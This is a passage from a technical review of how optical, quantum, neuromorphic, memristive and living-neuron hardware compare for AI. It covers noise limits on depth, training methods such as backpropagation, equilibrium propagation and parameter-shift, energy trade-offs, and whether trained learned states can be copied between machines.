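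### How many nonlinear steps it can chain

Adding layers increases depth only if something nonlinear happens between them. Consider two optical layers with weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Light that passes through both undergoes the single transformation

$$VW = \begin{pmatrix} 1-1 & -1+1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

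so the output is always 0. With a ReLU between the layers, the same weights compute XOR:

| Input | After W | Output without ReLU | After ReLU | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In most photonic processors, electronics apply the nonlinear function and restore the signal's strength. Keeping the signal as light from layer to layer avoids converting it to an electronic signal and back, but losses build up. If each layer lets through half the light, ten layers pass about a thousandth of it. Each additional bit of precision takes four times the light, so a signal that started with 8 bits would end with 3. An amplifier can restore the brightness but not the lost precision.

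Quantum gates are linear too, and a circuit without measurements is equivalent to a single matrix. This restricts quantum circuits less, because the matrix acts on amplitudes and not directly on the input bits. For example, the standard two-qubit gate CNOT swaps the states 10 and 11 and leaves 00 and 01 unchanged. This only reorders the four amplitudes, but the second bit now holds the XOR of the two inputs. The combined matrix for n qubits has 4ⁿ entries, so it is too big to write down for a large circuit. Until error correction works at scale, errors limit the depth of quantum circuits.

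Noise limits how many layers any analog system can use in sequence. If each layer adds an independent error of 1% and neither amplifies nor shrinks earlier errors, the total error after 100 layers is about √100 × 1% = 10%. Digital circuits avoid this buildup because each step restores a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1.

The effect is more drastic in systems that run for many steps. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied recurrent analog networks with Gaussian noise, which can occasionally produce an error of any size. They proved that no such network can reliably report whether an input of arbitrary length began with a 0. At each step, noise has at least a small probability c of erasing all trace of the past, so after r steps at most (1 − c)ʳ of the difference made by the first symbol survives. With c = 0.01,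 that is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps.

Digital memory has the same weakness in principle, since all its bits could flip at once, but the probability is too small to matter. Maass and Orponen proved that analog networks can also remember reliably if the noise never exceeds a small enough limit. For networks without loops, a practical remedy from Maass and Sontag is to multiply all the weights by a large factor. Each unit's output then stays close to its highest or lowest value, where noise barely moves it, so the analog network becomes effectively digital.

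Noise also limits how much capacity extra layers can add. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way as its weights vary. Maass and Orponen proved that noisy analog networks have an upper limit on this number that doesn't depend on the layers after the first hidden layer. These limits are very large, so it is unclear whether a practical machine would reach one.

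### How deep is a single neuron?

Beniaguev and colleagues provide the strongest-sounding evidence that single biological neurons perform complex computations. They simulated a neuron from a rat's cortex in great detail, fed it random spikes through thousands of synapses, and trained deep networks to predict its output to the millisecond. In the 2020 version, a good fit took seven layers with 128 channels each. When compared on one moment with a spike and one without, the network assigned a higher spike probability to the moment with the spike 99.1% of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed. A network with one hidden unit was enough to match a simple integrate-and-fire neuron.

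Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let current through only when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so nearby inputs strengthen one another. When the team removed the receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Later work has reduced the number. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the original results had almost levelled off at four layers. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, compared with around 10 million in the deep network. Their model, like a neuron, has memory units that fade slowly, while the deep network had to recompute the effect of past inputs at every moment. Many of the deep network's layers were apparently needed because its design was a poor match for the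 neuron's. Beniaguev and colleagues had themselves called their measure an upper bound.

Estimates for the whole brain depend on the number of parameters assumed per neuron. At 10 million per neuron, 86 billion neurons would be equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁷ parameters. At 8,000 per neuron, the total would be about 7 × 10¹⁴, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses.

Being hard to imitate also doesn't make something intelligent. A random-number generator a few lines long would be extremely hard for a neural network to imitate, but it isn't intelligent. The comparison is one-sided too, because it doesn't measure how many neurons it takes to multiply two 16-bit numbers exactly. And a neuron can't learn everything that a seven-layer network can. Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning in their picture changes only the synapses, which correspond to the first layer, while the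 other layers are fixed. The measure may still be useful for comparing cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons, partly because their branches are larger and more complex.

Recordings from living animals seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) predicted each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, with no terms for interactions between those neurons. This explained about 90% of the variability in mouse neurons and 62% in neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

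Both findings can be true. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, built a toy neuron with two branches, each of which responds strongly only when all three of its inputs are active. An additive model captured 55% of the available information when it used the individual inputs, 81% when it used the branches, and 99% when it used a single summary of the whole cell. The neuron looked simpler because the coarser measurements had discarded the complicated part. That effect can't explain Lynn's 90%, which is a share of all the variability. But Lynn's inputs are other neurons active at the same time, and they may predict a cell well because they receive similar signals. Predicting a cell well in this way doesn't show how it combines its synapses.

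### Does a richer substrate understand more deeply?

The claim that a richer substrate leads to deeper understanding has four premises:

1. Neurons, qubits and light have richer physics than a digital switch.
2. A computation can make use of that richness.
3. Rich units achieve more than the same resources spent on simple ones.
4. A system that can represent more understands more deeply.

Like quantum, neuromorphic, photonic and biological hardware, a transistor has rich physics, in the sense that it contains a great many atoms and its voltage varies continuously. Engineers deliberately ignore nearly all of this detail so that the transistor reliably represents a 0 or a 1.

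Whether a computation can use a system's richness depends on control and readout. Holevo's bound, Dambre and colleagues' limit and the results on noise all show that a system's usable capacity can be far smaller than a full description of it suggests. Dehghani distinguishes the information in a system from the information a given readout can reach, and people who argue from richness usually count only the first.

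There is some evidence that rich units are worthwhile. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) separately varied the number of neurons in a network and the complexity of each neuron. The networks had to add two spoken digits or predict the next character in Wikipedia text. With a fixed number of parameters, neurons of intermediate complexity did best. In the text task, quadrupling the number of parameters changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

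So the very simple units of today's AI may not be the best choice, and this is the strongest part of the case for learning from biology. But the gain levelled off and then reversed as the networks used fewer, more complex neurons. The experiment also ran entirely in software, so if richer units help, designers can program them on a GPU. New hardware would be worthwhile only if it ran them faster or with less energy.

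The weakest step in the argument is from representing more to understanding more. Capacity limits what a network can represent, and that limit is the same before training, when the network knows nothing, as it is afterwards. Understanding, meaning the ability to apply knowledge to unfamiliar problems, depends on what a system has learned. Language models can keep nearly all their accuracy when their weights are cut to 3 or 4 bits each, about as much as a synapse is thought to hold, so the precision of each weight doesn't seem to be what limits them.

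If a digital imitation of biological tissue gave the same answers to every question, no test of reasoning could tell the two apart. A claim that the tissue still understands more deeply would be about something like consciousness, and the number of states or layers in the hardware would not be evidence for it.

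## How each kind of hardware learns

A universal approximator can match almost any function if it has the right weights, but someone still has to find them. Trying every combination would take too long even for a tiny network. One with 100 one-bit weights has about 10³⁰ combinations, and testing a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years. Training works because an algorithm can calculate which way to adjust each weight. That calculation is efficient on digital hardware but mostly inefficient on the other substrates.

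### What backpropagation saves

The standard training algorithm, backpropagation, calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the error changes as each weight changes. Take a network with one input x and two weights, w and v, that computes h = ReLU(wx) and then y = vh. If x = 2, w = 1 and v = 3, then h = 2 and y = 6. Suppose the target is 5 and the error is (y − 5)². Backpropagation starts at the output and works back:

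1. The error changes by 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 per unit of y.
2. The gradient for v is 2 × h = 4.
3. The error changes by 2 × v = 6 per unit of h.
4. ReLU has a slope of 1 here, so the gradient for w is 6 × 1 × x = 12.

Both gradients are positive, so training lowers both weights a little.

In a large network, the result of step 3 for one neuron is reused for every weight that feeds into it. Each weight needs one MAC in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for its own gradient and one to pass the error down. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes about three times as much work as running the network once, however many weights there are. The obvious alternative, finite differences, requires changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network, so a model with 32 billion weights would need 32 billion extra runs for a single training step.

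The backward pass needs the activations from the forward run, the weights applied in reverse, and the slope of every nonlinear function. A GPU has all of these in memory. Physical substrates have no built-in backward pass, as Fischer and colleagues point out, so researchers have to approximate it or do without.

### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so backpropagation multiplies the error by a slope of zero almost everywhere. With surrogate gradients, the network still runs with real spikes, but the backward pass replaces the true slope with a smoother function, such as max(0, 1 − |V − θ|), where V is the neuron's membrane potential and θ is the threshold. If θ is 1 and a neuron reached V = 0.8 without firing, the true slope is 0 and the surrogate slope is 0.8. This gives the algorithm a signal that slightly larger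 weights might have made the neuron fire. However, the algorithm has to store the network's state at every time step, and Xu and colleagues note that this kind of training typically takes a lot of computing resources.

In the other method, conversion, developers train an ordinary network and then replace each activation with a number of spikes. Over 8 time steps a neuron can send between 0 and 8 spikes, so an activation of 0.37 becomes 3 spikes out of a possible 8, or 0.375. Matching 8-bit precision would take 255 steps, which increases delay and energy use.

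Conversion can also reduce accuracy. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) measures this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Conversion raised perplexity from 17.1 to 21.8 (27%) for GPT-2 Small and from 12.7 to 18.1 (43%) for GPT-2 Large. The greater loss in the larger model is a bad sign for that method. This pattern probably isn't inherent in conversion, since Xu and colleagues lost only four percentage points on question answering with a model about nine times as large as GPT-2 Large.

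The largest spiking language model in recent work has 76 billion parameters. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes how its developers converted an ordinary network and trained it further on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX. They used less than 2% of the data that comparable open models need, but the ordinary network had already learned from the rest. The 5-billion-parameter model in *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) also relied on an ordinary network's earlier training, since it inherited most of its weights. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter spiking model that relied on such training less directly, learning partly by imitating an ordinary "teacher" model.

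### Photonic and other analog devices

Developers of photonic chips usually train a digital model of the chip and then copy the weights to the chip itself. Accuracy often drops after this transfer, which *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* attributes to manufacturing variation, thermal drift and crosstalk between components.

*Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2022) introduced physics-aware training, which runs the forward pass on the device itself and uses a digital model only to calculate the slope. For example, a digital model might assume that a device computes y = wx when it really computes y = 1.2wx. For an input of 1 and a target of 1, training entirely on the digital model settles on w = 1, and the device then outputs 1.2. Physics-aware training measures that 1.2 and calculates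 an error of 0.2. The model's slope is 1 instead of 1.2, but it has the right sign, so repeated steps lower w to about 0.83 and bring the output to 1.

In the team's main experiment, a laser pulse passed repeatedly through a crystal to classify seven spoken vowels. Training on a digital model gave at most about 40% accuracy, even though the model was accurate and included realistic noise, while physics-aware training reached 93%. The team also trained a vibrating metal plate to recognise handwritten digits with 87% accuracy, close to what a simple linear classifier achieves in software. Without the plate's contribution, accuracy fell to the 10% expected by chance.

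Another method, simultaneous perturbation, needs no model of the device. It changes all the weights at once in a random direction and measures whether the error goes up or down. For a simulated chip with 1,796 adjustable parameters, *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) used 16 runs per training step, two for each of eight random directions, where finite differences would take 3,592. The paper presents the number of runs as independent of the number of parameters, which is true for each step. However, eight random directions out of 1,796 capture less than half a percent of the gradient (by squared length), so each step is much noisier, and larger networks generally need more steps.

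Some hardware can produce its own gradient. Many optical components pass light equally well in both directions, a property called reciprocity. Sending light backwards through them multiplies it by the transposed weight matrix (rows and columns swapped), as step 3 of backpropagation requires. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz et al., 2026) shows when this gives an exact gradient from just two experiments, one forward and one backward. For linear systems reciprocity is enough, even if the device loses or amplifies light. Systems that are nonlinear as they evolve must also be able to retrace their motion, which ordinary loss or gain generally prevents. This is a difficulty for deep networks, which need nonlinear steps, because real chips lose light.

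Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025), in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, avoided the problem by building separate components for the slopes of the nonlinear functions. Their chip matched an ideal digital model on two classification tasks and learned to compensate for its manufacturing defects. It has 2 inputs, 8 hidden neurons and 1 output, with 24 weights in total. A microcontroller still calculates the output neuron's activation and the final error.

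The largest model trained with the help of light is far bigger, though light does a much smaller share of the computation. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to every layer through a fixed random matrix instead of the transposed weights used in backpropagation. The network adapts during training until this random feedback becomes useful. Light performs a very large random matrix multiplication when it scatters through a disordered material. The team trained a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters on film dialogue, and 330 million of those parameters received the optical signal directly.

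Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 for ordinary backpropagation. The model could use only 24 tokens of context, and its sentences tended not to follow from one another. It was an ordinary digital model that ran on a GPU throughout. In a separate speed test on a very wide, 96-layer network, the optical method was slightly faster than backpropagation, taking 13.09 milliseconds per example compared with 13.39.

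### Equilibrium propagation

Networks of springs or resistors settle into a state of minimum energy (or a similar quantity) without being programmed to. Equilibrium propagation uses this settling to find gradients. The system first settles with only the input applied, and its state gives the answer. Then a weak force of strength β pulls the output towards the target, and the system settles again. The gradient for each weight comes from the difference between the two states at that weight, divided by β.

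For example, suppose a system minimises the energy ½(h − wx)² with w = 1 and x = 2, so it settles at h = 2. If the target is 3 and the error is ½(h − 3)², the true gradient for w is x(wx − 3) = −2. A pull of β = 0.1 moves the system to

$$h = \frac{2 + 0.1\times 3}{1.1} = 2.091$$

and the estimated gradient is −2 × 0.091/0.1 = −1.82. Pushing the output away from the target with the same strength gives −2.22. The average of the two, −2.02, is much closer to the truth.

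In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used this two-sided version to train a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% when trained with backpropagation. This is strong evidence that the method itself can scale. But the team simulated the network on GPUs, and says it is unclear whether this kind of network could run efficiently on physical hardware.

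Physical versions, built from resistors, memristive devices or springs, are still very small. According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2024), some also need external digital memory to hold the first state while the second one settles, which reduces the energy saving.

### Quantum circuits

Backpropagation through a quantum circuit would need the amplitudes at each stage, but measuring them destroys the state, and copying an unknown quantum state is impossible. The usual substitute is the parameter-shift rule. When a circuit contains a gate that rotates a qubit by an angle θ, the average measured output normally has the form f(θ) = a + b cos θ + c sin θ. Its slope is exactly

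$$f'(\theta) = \frac{f(\theta + \pi/2) - f(\theta - \pi/2)}{2}$$

For example, if f(θ) = cos θ, the formula gives (−sin θ − sin θ)/2 = −sin θ, which is the correct derivative. Large shifts help on noisy hardware because finite differences would require measuring a tiny change.

The number of runs is the problem. Each parameter needs two versions of the circuit, and each version needs many runs, because a single measurement gives only one random outcome. With a billion parameters and 1,000 runs per version, which leaves a statistical error of about 3%, one gradient takes

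$$10^9 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 2\times10^{12}\ \text{runs}$$

for a single training example. At one microsecond per run that is 23 days, and a circuit with a billion adjustable gates would take far longer than a microsecond. Backpropagation gets the gradient of a classical network of that size for the work of about three runs. Random perturbation reduces the number of quantum runs per step but has the same noise problem as on photonic chips. The proposal that Wolf and colleagues examined, which turns the whole training process into linear equations, avoids the parameter-shift rule but runs into readout instead.

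Many quantum circuits also have barren plateaus, regions where the gradient is almost zero in every direction. In a sufficiently random circuit, nearly every setting of the angles gives almost the same average output, and the typical gradient shrinks to about 2^(−n/2) for n qubits. With 50 qubits that is 3 × 10⁻⁸. Distinguishing it from zero takes about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at one microsecond per run.

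Researchers know how to design circuits without barren plateaus, usually by confining the state to a small part of the space of amplitudes. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) argues that this confinement often removes the reason for using a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can usually simulate a calculation that stays in a small enough space. The paper supports this case by case for many common designs but doesn't prove it for all trainable circuits.

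The argument also allows for a quantum device to first collect data for the classical simulation, so the device may still be essential. A clearer exception, mentioned by Tomašev and colleagues, is a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that some generative quantum models, which learn to produce samples, are both trainable and beyond classical computers. Huang and colleagues also demonstrated this experimentally. Easy training and quantum advantage can therefore coexist, although nobody has shown that they do for a task like language modelling.

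### Neural cultures

A neural culture changes its own synapses by rules that experimenters can influence but can't set. In the early 2000s, Shahaf and Marom stimulated a culture until it gave a chosen response, then stopped the stimulation. Schottlender and colleagues identify this as the first demonstration of feedback-driven learning in a dish. DishBrain instead followed each hit with a regular burst of stimulation and each miss with random stimulation.

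Besides the free energy principle, Hebb's rule could explain why this works. Under this rule, a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it fire together. A regular burst makes the same groups of neurons fire together each time, so it may strengthen the same connections. Random stimulation activates different groups each time and may weaken whatever pattern came before the miss. The evidence so far doesn't settle which explanation is right.

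Neither explanation gives the experimenter a way to assign credit, meaning to work out which synapses caused a success or failure and adjust them. If each of a culture's 800,000 neurons has 1,000 synapses, the culture has 800 million synapses, and the electrodes can't measure or set the strength of a chosen synapse. A hit or a miss provides at most one bit of information about performance, so 70 rallies provide at most 70 bits, whereas backpropagation calculates a separate number for every weight at every step. Brains evidently solve this problem somehow, but the solution may depend on structures and chemical signals that a culture lacks.

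### Do living neurons need fewer examples?

People learn language from far fewer words than AI models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before adolescence, while Momeni and colleagues put the training data of leading language models at trillions of tokens. This evidence comes from whole brains, so it doesn't show how efficiently neuron cultures learn.

The main evidence that cultures learn quickly is Khajehnejad and colleagues' finding that they beat three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms after about 70 rallies of Pong. The comparison depends on the choice of algorithms, which were slow starters, and on what counts as a sample. A culture could receive between 4,800 and 48,000 pulses about the ball in a 20-minute session, at 4 to 40 pulses per second, so its learning looks much slower if each pulse counts as a sample.

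Learning from few examples is also less useful if the learning doesn't last. DishBrain's cultures seemed to start again in every session, whereas software keeps what it has learned. Nobody seems to have published a fairer test, which would give the cultures and the software the same inputs, let their developers tune them on other games, and then measure how they do on a new game over several days.

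### What training on GPUs does to energy claims

Except in neural cultures, most of the training described here still runs on GPUs, so a new chip's energy saving applies mainly to inference. If inference makes up a share s of a model's lifetime energy and the new chip reduces it by a factor g, then

$$\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{old}}} = (1-s) + \frac{s}{g}$$

Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of the energy in commercial use. If the share is 90%, a chip that runs inference on a tenth of the energy reduces the total by a factor of 5.3, and even inference that used no energy would reduce it only tenfold. If inference is half the total, the same chip reduces the total by a factor of 1.8.

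Conversion itself uses energy. SpikingBrain2.0's conversion took about 4,656 GPU-hours on A100s, or 6.7 gigajoules at their rated 400 watts. A neuromorphic chip that saved 0.1 joules per token would have to produce 67 billion tokens to offset that. One system running at the speed of the Loihi 2 language model would take 51 years, so conversion saves energy overall only if many systems use the converted model.

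Adding optical hardware can increase the total energy used in training. Wang and colleagues' optical unit drew less than 30 watts, but their language experiment kept a GPU system running ten times as long as backpropagation would have, so it probably used more energy overall. Momeni and colleagues say that training by physical dynamics could eventually use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs. They say equilibrium propagation would save energy only if it were built without digital processing or external memory.

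## Scaling, copying and maintaining trained systems

The number of machines that can use a trained network depends on whether an operator can copy its design, its training procedure or its learned state. Copying the design produces another untrained machine. Copying the training procedure means training each new machine from the start, which takes as much work as before and may lead to somewhat different behaviour. Copying the learned state transfers everything that training changed, so the new machine works immediately.

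Manufacturers can at least roughly copy the design of any of these machines, and a laboratory can grow another neural culture by following the same protocol. The substrates differ much more in whether anyone can copy a learned state.

Copying the design of a hardwired chip also copies its learned state. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, describe the HC1, a digital chip from the start-up Taalas with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built in at the factory. It reportedly runs about ten times faster than a GPU on about a tenth of the power. Updating the model requires a new chip. Wright, Wang and colleagues would also like to build networks into analog materials such as nanostructured glass. Small manufacturing errors would make each copy slightly different, and programmable circuits around the material might have to correct for them.

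### Mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) distinguishes two ways to build a learning machine. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise fabrication, but the same model can run on different machines, so it isn't lost when one of them fails. A low-power analog machine could instead learn to use the quirks of its own hardware. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what the machine has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

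Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, distinguishes mortal from immortal computation using the instruction set, the list of basic operations that a whole family of processors can perform. A computation is immortal if it consists entirely of these shared operations, and mortal otherwise. Kleiner also notes that Hinton's idea has two readings. A mortal computation might be an ordinary one whose details the programmer doesn't know, or it might use physical properties that go beyond ordinary computation. The difference matters for copying because, in the first case, better measurements could supply the missing details.

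Hinton favors digital systems mainly because they can share what they learn. Thousands of copies of a model can each train on different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy gains from what the others learned. An analog machine can pass on its knowledge only by having another machine imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". In a 2025 talk, described on the page for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said averaging makes digital systems millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

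A rough calculation suggests that copying a model's weights transfers information far faster than teaching a student model through text. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.12 trillion bits, which a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second transfers in 1.4 seconds. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so sending that many bits as text would take at least 67 billion tokens. This exaggerates the gap, because many of the bits in the weights are redundant and a student doesn't need to match every weight. A teacher that outputs its probabilities for all possible tokens also conveys more than one that outputs only its chosen token.

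Digital hardware lets copies of a model share what they learn by averaging their weights, but the copies must start from the same weights and stay fairly similar, so separately trained models usually can't share this way. For example, two networks can each compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) but have their two hidden neurons in opposite order. Their input weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average to (0, 0), so the combined network always outputs 0.

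### Neuromorphic chips on both sides of the line

On some brain-like hardware, a trained network can survive the failure of the chip it runs on. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are digital, so an operator can load the same weights onto a thousand chips and get the same network each time. If a chip keeps learning after installation, the operator has to read out the new weights first, but they are still digital and can be copied exactly.

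In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) use the term "mortal computation" for memristive chips. Individual memristors vary, and programming them is imprecise, so the weights on the chip differ from the intended ones. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that developers can't train a network once and copy it from chip to chip without at least fine-tuning it on the system that will run it.

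A simulation published the same month suggests that this is too pessimistic. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated language models on resistive memory one day after programming, with 6-bit converters. The average score of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, but rearranging the calculation raised it to 72.2% without retraining.

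The method subtracts the average input, which digital circuits can handle separately, and spreads out large weights. Suppose four weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The chip must fit the 4 into its limited range of conductances, which leaves little room for fine distinctions between weights. A fixed rotation turns the weights into 2, 2, 2 and −2. The largest is now half as big, so the chip can use twice the conductance per unit of weight, and a given conductance error changes a weight by half as much. Digital circuits undo the rotation afterwards. If this works as well on real chips, the digital file remains the master copy and each memristive chip holds a slightly noisy version of it.

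Mortality is more of a problem when a chip learns in place. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) presents it as an advantage that weights trained this way compensate for the chip's fixed flaws, but those weights then suit only that chip. The device in the physics-aware training example computes y = 1.2wx, so it needs w = 0.83 to output 1 when x = 1. On a second device that computes y = 0.9wx, the same weight gives 0.75. An engineer who knew both factors could convert the weight to 1.11, but with millions of devices and flaws that interact, measuring all the factors may take more work than training again.

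The learned state can still be read out of the hardware. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained arrays of up to 8,064 memristive devices to tell four species of bear apart. In their two-layer experiments, they measured the conductance of every device and calculated the network's outputs in software from those measurements, with about 90% accuracy. They had therefore already copied what the network learned off the chip as a list of numbers, which fits the interpretation of mortal computation as a lack of information.

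### Photonic processors with digital weights

Lightmatter's processor keeps its weights in digital memory, so its models, like a GPU's, can be copied to other machines and outlast the hardware they run on. The optical parts need far more upkeep than the memory. Lightmatter reports that dedicated circuits control and stabilise each of the roughly one million photonic elements. This allows different processors to perform nearly the same multiplication when they load the same weights.

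Without such control, small temperature changes can ruin the result. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) used a simplified digital model to train a network for a small microring chip. In theory, the network recognised 98% of handwritten digits. On the real chip, it recognised 80% at 22 °C, and as few as 7% when the temperature varied between 21 and 23 °C.

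Their remedy is to train for settings that still work when they are slightly wrong. At each step, the algorithm first shifts the settings in the direction that increases the error fastest, then calculates the gradient from there. With this training, the same chip reached 97% at 22 °C, and 91% at 20 °C with no temperature control.

The method also makes trained networks easier to copy. In a simulation, the team trained a network on one photonic chip and moved its settings to others with large manufacturing errors. After the move, accuracy fell to 58.6% with an earlier method of on-device training but was 95.2% with the new one. This is the opposite of Hinton's proposal, because the method gives up any benefit from one chip's quirks so that the network can run on many chips.

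Sharing calibration across chips can also reduce the work of calibrating them. Gao and Zheng (2026), in *LCAP*, simulated 30 photonic chips of the same design. With identical settings, the chips averaged 80.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, and the worst scored 60.2%. A single correction learned from 80 earlier chips raised the average to 92.7% and the worst to 89.2%. Adding a correction for each chip, based on 32 test signals, raised the average only to 93.4%. This suggests that most of the loss comes from errors common to all the chips. However, the simulation gave every chip the same fixed error pattern as part of its errors, and chips from a real factory may have less in common.

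### The no-cloning theorem

Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies any unknown quantum state, and the proof is short. Suppose a machine takes a qubit with amplitude a for 0 and b for 1, plus a blank qubit in state 0, and is supposed to produce two independent copies. The four amplitudes of such a pair, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, are

$$(a^2,\ ab,\ ab,\ b^2)$$

The machine must turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations are linear, so what it does to those two states determines what it does to every combination of them. The actual output is

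$$(a,\ 0,\ 0,\ b)$$

The results match only if ab = 0, which means the qubit was already 0 or 1. With a = b = 1/√2, for example, two copies would have all four amplitudes equal to 1/2, but the machine produces amplitudes of 1/√2, 0, 0 and 1/√2. The two output qubits are entangled, and neither is an independent copy of the original.

A typical quantum machine-learning model can be copied despite the no-cloning theorem, because its trained settings are the rotation angles of its gates, which are stored as ordinary numbers in a file. Any number of quantum computers can load that file, but each still needs its own calibration because its qubits and control signals differ slightly from those of the others.

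The theorem does matter if the learned state is itself a quantum state, as in Zhao and colleagues' method of learning from a stream of data. An operator who still had the data could rebuild the state by repeating the training. If nobody had saved the data, the state could not be backed up. Quantum teleportation could move the state to another machine, but only by destroying the original.

### Reading and rewriting a neural culture

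No present method can copy the learned state of a neural culture, because that would require measuring the strengths of hundreds of millions of synapses and then setting the same strengths in another culture. Electrodes can't do either. Light can activate individual neurons if researchers first modify the cells genetically, but it can't set each synapse to a chosen strength. The second culture would also have grown its own wiring, so many synapses in the first would have no counterpart in the second.

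Connectomes, maps of the connections between neurons, are the nearest thing to a readout. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published one of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A culture of 800,000 neurons might have 800 million synapses, which is the same order of magnitude as the mouse map.

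Both maps came from dead tissue, cut into slices about 40 nanometres thick and photographed with electron microscopes. They show which neurons connect, where, and roughly how large each synapse is. They don't directly show how strongly a synapse acts, the state of its receptors, most electrical connections between cells, or the rules by which synapses change. The MICrONS team partly made up for this by recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive.

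Wiring alone is still informative. A simple spiking simulation built from the fly map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But a fly is born with much of its wiring for these behaviours, whereas a culture that learns Pong in a few sessions may do so mainly through changes in synaptic strength, which a map captures least well. Even if a map did capture these changes, it would allow a digital simulation of the culture but not a second living one, and making the map would destroy the original culture.

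### What limits the size of each system

Patel and Singh point out that a large digital model doesn't fit on one chip, so links between chips become a main constraint. Manufacturing is another, and they cite an International Energy Agency analysis in which the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025 lasts until at least the end of 2027. Digital neuromorphic chips don't use this memory, but they need even more links because each chip holds so few weights.

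Memristive chips are further behind. Wright, Wang and colleagues report that the largest programmable arrays store about a million parameters each, and whole chips fewer than 100 million. A 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 700 such chips. Loading the weights also takes time, because each device must be repeatedly pulsed and checked. *HARP* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the noisy checks as the main bottleneck. If every weight took ten rounds of one microsecond each, loading them one at a time would take eight days, or about 17 minutes with 700 chips loading in parallel.

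Optical loss limits the size of photonic chips built as interferometer meshes. In a mesh with N inputs, light crosses about N interferometers in a row. If each one loses 2% of the light, 27% gets through a mesh with 64 inputs, 7.5% with 128 and 0.003% with 512. A general weight matrix needs two meshes, so the loss applies twice. Ring-based designs avoid the long chain, but they divide the light among all the outputs and need a separate wavelength for each input.

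Wiring makes superconducting quantum computers hard to scale. Most of today's machines have at least one cable per qubit running from room temperature into the refrigerator, and every cable carries heat in. A typical refrigerator can remove only about 20 microwatts at its coldest stage, which is at 0.02 kelvin. A machine with 60 logical qubits might require roughly 53,000 physical qubits, and each qubit's wiring could then bring no more than 0.4 nanowatts into that stage. Larger machines will probably need control electronics inside the refrigerator, cables that many qubits share, or several linked refrigerators.

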